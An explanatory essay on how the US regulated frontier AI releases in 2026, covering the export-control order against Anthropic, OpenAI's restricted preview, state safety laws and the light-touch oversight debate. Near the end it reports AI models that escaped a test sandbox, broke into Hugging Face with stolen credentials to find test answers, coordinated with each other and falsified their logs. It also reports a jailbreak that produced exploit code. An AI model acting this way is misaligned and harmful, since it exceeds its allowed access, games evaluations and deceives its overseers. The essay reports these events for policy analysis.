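By May the White House had drafted an executive order on reviewing models before release. It invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the President that morning. He reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could become licensing, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Trump said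 he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

A leaked draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, officials would have had about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, compared with about two if each took 30 days.

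The President's supporters disagreed about the plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked for mandatory testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought cancelling the order would leave officials to deal with companies case by case through back channels. They also predicted that if a dangerous model appeared, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days after they published.

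### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June 2026. Most of the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the security of the government's own computers. It also sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can share and repair software flaws. Section 3 deals with new models and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process, which works like this:

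1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's hacking and other cyber abilities.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
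3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. A developer that wanted to release a model to partners on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September. The public would then wait until the partners' exclusive access ended, and the order does not limit how long that can last.

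The government justifies the delay by arguing that defenders need a head start. If a model can find flaws in a bank's software, the bank should be able to use it to look for them before criminals can. This also explains why the order covers only cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer may have to ask to find out whether its model qualifies. The Congressional Research Service sees other gaps: developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the danger. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal computer systems would also give spies a reason to attack those systems.

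Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it is narrower than a promise never to require a licence. Another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The letter of 12 June therefore did not break the order's terms, although it was hard to reconcile with how most readers understood the order.

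### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its defence partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world.

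Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- The export regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

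The second ground fits the stated danger but not an order this broad. A rule meant to keep the models from Chinese and Russian spies also applied to a hospital in Canada and to Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it that way. Both grounds also depend on the contested idea that answering a user's prompt can be an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

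In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, said at a July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the process used for licence applications, in which the State, Defense and Energy Departments have a say. He may well be right about the second ground, but that does not answer the members' question about the first, which has its own procedure.

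### Why every customer lost access

The letter concerned foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

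An imperfect check would not have solved the problem either. If a model had a million foreign users and the company blocked 99% of them, each of the remaining 10,000 could still put it in breach of an order that threatened criminal penalties. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, it is hard to see how the company could have complied that evening while keeping the models on.

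### What the two sides said about the danger

Officials told the press that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get round its safeguards with carefully chosen prompts. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Lutnick's letter gave the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as the legal reason.

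The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was ordinary defensive work. It tried the same tasks on other models and found that eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

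Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but others can check this claim by running those models. If it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 kept nothing from a foreign spy who already had Kimi. The government's better argument is that one successful bypass may lead to others, and that the model behind Fable's safeguards was far more capable than Kimi. Mayer Brown accepted that the reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern.

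The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Both accounts could be true if one office cleared the model and another became alarmed after hearing from Amazon, in which case poor coordination between the offices would be more to blame than the company.

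Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers who tested the original and the improved safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Unless the government publishes its evaluation, outsiders can't tell how the department got from CAISI's findings to a worldwide ban.

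More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that others suspected the Pentagon dispute had motivated the restrictions, because the department had singled out one company without explaining why. There is no direct evidence of that motive, and two weeks later the government also restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it had better relations. But OpenAI agreed to hold its model back and received no letter.

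### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because a few dozen known organisations are easier to trust than the general public.

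On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine programming.

In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, staff to work with the testers, and a "significant" share of its computing power for government testing and research. Unlike the charge on chip sales to China, these terms clearly relate to the risk. But Anthropic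 negotiated them from a weak position, because its best products were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a fair and transparent process. But it argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

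Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on how much it adds to existing tools. If officials had agreed to such a scale beforehand, it might have prevented the shutdown, or at least shortened the argument about evidence.

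### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had started discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration before the Anthropic letter. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to start with a small group of approved users. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's.

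OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the quickest way to a general release.

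In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level in its safety policy. It also admitted that tests could not cover every way of combining the model with other tools, which is a fair argument for some kind of staged release.

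CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would go on general release on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given the company a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

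That is legally correct, since OpenAI had received no letter and could have launched on 26 June without breaking any rule. But the government had just forced the models of OpenAI's main rival off the market, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A company that hears this from the official who runs export licensing will probably not treat the path as optional.

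### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August, roughly on time, and discussed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies that attended agreed to it, according to Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

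The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an enemy could learn which abilities worry the government. It is much harder to justify hiding the procedure, such as who gets early access and what happens if officials and a company disagree.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but that the text does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30-day review, companies would limit which employees could use the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log access in detail. Those measures would make the model harder to steal during the review, but they could slow the company's work on it.

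The framework excludes open models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release, even though a developer can never take back published weights. The exclusion also covers Chinese open-weight models, which the government could not easily have reviewed anyway. The exclusion probably reflects a wish to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but it means the review protects defenders only until an open model catches up with the reviewed ones.

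Smaller developers complained that they did not know the rules. On 9 September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups from the left and right wanted the framework published and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the framework can plan a launch around it, while a small company and its investors have to guess whether its next model will qualify.

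The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and losing such testers would make the reviews worse. By December OpenAI and Anthropic were also consulting the government on what to publish about cryptography.

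### Licence, veto or partnership?

The system looks different on paper from how it worked in June and July:

| | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| If the government does nothing | The company releases the model | OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied; after the letter, Anthropic could not supply any foreigner |
| Who must prove what | Nobody has to prove anything | The company must reassure officials, without a published standard |
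| When the government learns of it | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, if the company takes part | Often earlier, through CAISI and direct talks |
| What the government can do | Test the model and help to choose partners | Ask for a delay, or impose an export licence overnight |
| Who can challenge the decision | There is no formal decision to challenge | The company or an affected customer can try, on narrow grounds |

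The review of AI models before release is formally a partnership, but officials also have a veto in the form of the is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement when they use it. Anthropic went through partnership, veto and licence requirement in less than a month, starting with voluntary tests and ending with new promises of cooperation.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that this amounts to licensing. It accepts that no single step creates a licensing system but argues that together they do, since the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else does. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* drew the same conclusion within days of the June letter. The conclusion describes fairly well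 how a large developer has to plan, but as a general rule it rests on two cases, both from before the framework existed. A better test would be a company releasing a covered model against officials' wishes and then either receiving a letter or suffering no penalty.

The system also falls a little short of ordinary licensing, in which applicants know the standard, get a written decision and can usually appeal. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the arrangement "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico, reported by PYMNTS. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks, which left them with no experts or procedures ready. The administration could answer that Mythos appeared suddenly, that Congress had given it no better tool, and that it let both companies' models out within three weeks. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate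 and that another president might have done the same.

His larger worry is favouritism. A president who can choose trusted partners in secret could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other, or delay one company while letting its rival go ahead. Conner does not claim that either has happened, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had, because the rules and the list of partners are both private.

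The government's clearest gain is information. Its testers see models before the public does and can talk to the engineers who built them. Neither a veto nor an ordinary export licence would give the government that access. It could probably have kept most of this benefit without secrecy, since the agreements with CAISI were already public.

The US government's decisions are much harder to challenge. The executive order creates no rights enforceable in court, and export law shields most licensing decisions from ordinary review. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June letter and asked a judge to cancel it, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the immediate harm and may have left the court with little to decide. The customers who waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 had even weaker grounds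 to sue, because OpenAI had agreed to the delay.

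## The case for and against light-touch oversight of AI

Under light-touch oversight, a company can release an AI model without asking permission. It must publish its safety plans and report serious accidents, and it can be sued if the model does damage. Officials may test the model before release if the company agrees. Most American critics of AI licensing want some version of this, and three states already require the disclosures.

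### What the state laws require

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required leading AI developers to hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower and less strict bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an early draft of SB 53 as "a light-touch approach". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 is better than SB 1047 because it leaves room for experiment while giving the state information about risks.

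SB 53's main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. SB 53 defines catastrophic risks using the same thresholds of casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act. About every three months, developers also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use in-house, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The law does not say how safe a model must be, so a company with a weak framework complies if it publishes the framework and follows it.

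New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's final version dropped a separate test based on training cost (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*) and cut the maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois added a compulsory audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a first for any state.

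| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

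Developers sell the same models in every state, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion, so bad publicity probably worries these companies more than the fines do.

Ordinary law applies on top of these duties. A business harmed by an AI model can sue, but it may struggle to prove who was at fault. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it. Lorica, a technology writer who is wary of new regulation, also doubts that insurers can price risks with so little history.

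### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump wants fewer state rules on AI. In Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

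None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. EPIC seems right about the executive order, since a president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state but cannot decide the case. The FTC's theory is less certain, and no court had ruled on it by late November.

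Legal pressure can change a state's law without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and faced lawsuits over it from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2026, before any court had decided the cases, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that this removed many safety and testing requirements. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly passing the kind of rules Trump had warned against.

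Congress could settle the matter but has not. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would copy the three state laws into federal law and then bar the states from adding more (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

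Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would instead make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could insist on 24 but could not allow 15 days. Somebody would also have to decide whether Illinois's yearly audit protects people more than a federal verifier does, which is harder than comparing deadlines. In early December 2026 no federal law overrode the state laws, so California's was in force and the other two were due to start on 1 January.

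### Whether officials can judge a model

Supporters of light-touch oversight often begin with how fast AI is changing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the systems.

The best reply to doubts about officials' expertise is that they learn by doing the work. The nuclear regulator approved NuScale's second reactor design two months early after a slow first review, and staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, have tested unreleased models since 2024. Disclosure can also teach officials. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own safeguards and officials checking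 what they report. They expect the state to need stronger rules in time.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan and has since joined OpenAI, takes a position between the two. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that he and the law professor Kevin Frazier suggested that companies voluntarily show CAISI any model with new kinds of ability a few weeks before release. Officials could then warn the people at risk, but they could not stop the release.

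California's experience suggests that rapid change can undermine light-touch laws too. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A state official told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The legislators had drawn up a list of dangerous incidents in 2025 and left out the kind that happened first. A disclosure law still depends on officials correctly guessing what will matter, although a wrong guess does less harm than it would under a licence.

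Testing also helps only if the people who test have some influence on the decision. In June 2026, CAISI researchers thought well of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, but the Commerce Department still forced it off the market. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds a related fault in the current voluntary review, where the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and take no money from AI developers. This would take time, but it would give outsiders with the right clearance a chance to catch a mistake.

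Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety in isolation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information on whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put most defences where attacks arrive, for example by filtering email and fixing software vulnerabilities. They support transparency rules but oppose restricting who can have the technology.

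This argument is persuasive about fraud. It works less well for the Hugging Face break-in, where there was no malicious user and the danger came from what the models did during a test. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) argued that regulating uses can be just as onerous as regulating models, because the rules fall on the many businesses that use AI as well as the few that build it.

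### What drug approval cost and what it prevented

Requiring approval delays products that would have helped people, and drugs are the best-studied example. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or asked for more time. In 1962 Congress in effect replaced this veto with a licence, by requiring the FDA's approval and proof that the drug worked.

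The economist Sam Peltzman measured the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used figures from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the new law. They actually introduced less than half that number. He also found little sign that the law had reduced the money people wasted on drugs that did not work. He estimated that, on balance, the law harmed patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

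Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, regulation explains the remaining factor of two, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold American fall.

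Peltzman probably also underestimated the benefits. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had acted on more than 3,400 products and found about 1,050 of them, or roughly 30%, ineffective. Counting new drugs misses the benefit of keeping such products off the market, because each missing drug counts as a loss even if it was useless.

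The thalidomide disaster persuaded Congress to act, but it does not settle whether regulators need more than a veto. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Under the older law, the FDA's veto was enough to keep the drug off the American market because a careful reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence.

Later evidence suggests that slow reviews came partly from a shortage of reviewers. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. Congress kept the same standard of proof. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew.

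AI review would take less time than drug approval, where most of the delay comes from years of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late. But a new drug can stay useful for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year, so even a few months' delay would remove much of its value.

### Small companies and open models

The drug law also seems to have helped large companies at the expense of small ones. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that the law sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller drug firms. Larger firms became less productive too, but gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

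OpenAI has argued for both lighter and stricter regulation of AI. In 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules, it told California Governor Gavin Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to meet stricter security rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that this could create a "moat" around established firms, but that the rules might still be necessary.

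With a revenue threshold, start-ups below it pay nothing, but the burden on companies above it is still uneven. If monitoring costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The threshold also gives a growing company a reason to stay just below it. On balance, the objection is stronger against secret or complicated rules, such as the unpublished federal framework, than against rules in general.

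Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor what users do or withdraw a dangerous version, so a licence that required either would ban these models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a single failure would affect everyone and fewer outsiders could study the technology. Even Wiener, who wants stricter rules, has said that "the genie is out of the bottle" because so many models are already free to download.

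### Political retaliation

A government that can refuse permission can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Loesel, writing for the James Madison Institute, warns that officials might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He writes that China's register of algorithms began as a light requirement that applied after launch, and became a licence when officials started withholding approval until models met their political standards.

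Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, makes a similar argument for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He opposes an "FDA for AI" but thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, under a law that defines its powers, and companies can challenge its reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate privately to get an export order lifted, and the public learned the reasons for the order from the press.

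The Center for American Progress, on the left, fears the same abuse and also wants Congress to act. It would consider giving the President a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any use of this power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Cato and the Center for American Progress disagree about how much oversight AI needs, so their agreement that oversight should rest on a public law carries some weight.

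It is less clear whether courts would protect a company. The FDA's handling of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, supports both sides. Campaigners asked the FDA in 2001 to allow its sale without a prescription. Officials under two presidents delayed or restricted it, and in 2011 the health secretary overruled the FDA's own scientists. In 2013 a federal judge found that the decision was politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The court did correct the abuse, but only 12 years after the request, and an AI company would need an answer within weeks.

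Officials could retaliate against AI companies even without a licensing law. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the Commerce Department's export order both relied on powers written for other purposes. A new law would reduce that risk only if it also stopped officials from using those older powers to bypass it.

### Competition from abroad

In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of his first executive order on AI review because he worried about America's lead over China. The concern is reasonable, since if an American company has to wait for a review and a Chinese one does not, customers may move to the Chinese model, and the dangerous ability becomes available anyway.

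How much a review reduces the American lead depends on what the company may do while it waits. Suppose each model spends 30 days in review before release, but the company can keep using it internally and start work on the next one. Customers then get each model 30 days later than they otherwise would, and the delay does not grow. If the best open-weight model is three months behind, the American lead in products shrinks from three months to two. A rule that stopped internal use would reduce the lead further, because companies use their newest models to build the next ones, so each delay would add to the last.

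Some reviews also help a country compete. A rival that steals a model gains all its capabilities at once, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI did not fully control its own test systems. Officials who insist on better security may delay an American company by a month but protect it from a much greater loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time. OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it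 were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. He is probably right that a limit on one number would affect how companies build models more than how capable those models are.

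A voluntary agreement also restrains only those who join it. But the proposal shows that the head of a leading AI company no longer thinks competition rules out every limit. Anthropic has gone further in one respect by supporting a law that would let officials block unsafe models.

### Whether companies are careful enough on their own

AI companies have good reasons to avoid disasters, including the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and employees' disapproval, and they have acted on them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in although California did not require it to, and paused some work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger security. In September an OpenAI model again got limited internet access through a badly configured network, and the company paused some training.

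But the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against relying on caution. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models got out of OpenAI's hacking test. The test system could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software from public libraries. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face and look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own testing.

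An outside investigation found that the models had been working as agents, with many copies acting over long periods without supervision. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents left notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some had falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the investigators could examine only 18 days from late June to mid-July. They also agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards or response had worked, so OpenAI decided which questions outsiders could ask about its own accident.

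Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's within days, so OpenAI was not unusually careless. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the incidents triggered California's law. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems after a mistake connected a simulated test to the internet. The models discounted signs that the targets were real. Several competing companies made similar mistakes in the same year, which suggests that the usual incentives were too weak or that the companies did not understand the danger well enough to respond to them.

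The law gave AI companies little extra reason to be careful. SB 53 requires reports mainly of incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes some deceptive behaviour in tests designed to bring it out. American hacking law generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose models attacked a target nobody had chosen. California's attorney general is investigating. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Its yearly audits might have found the flaw in the test system, but they could easily have missed it, since OpenAI's own engineers did not know about it.

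It is also unclear how well companies follow existing rules. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a model, but OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain limits.

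The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a company's interests can fail to protect the public even when a regulator has to approve the product. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not learn of the change. In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, a House of Representatives committee found in its 2020 investigation.

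A faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed less than five months later, killing 157. The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so even an enormous financial incentive did not make the company careful.

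This case counts against light-touch oversight, but also against licences that let companies supply or pay their own examiners. Lorica makes the same point about credit-rating agencies, which took money from banks and gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail. In 2020 Congress kept delegation in aviation but gave the FAA more say over which company employees could act on its behalf, and made interfering with those employees an offence.

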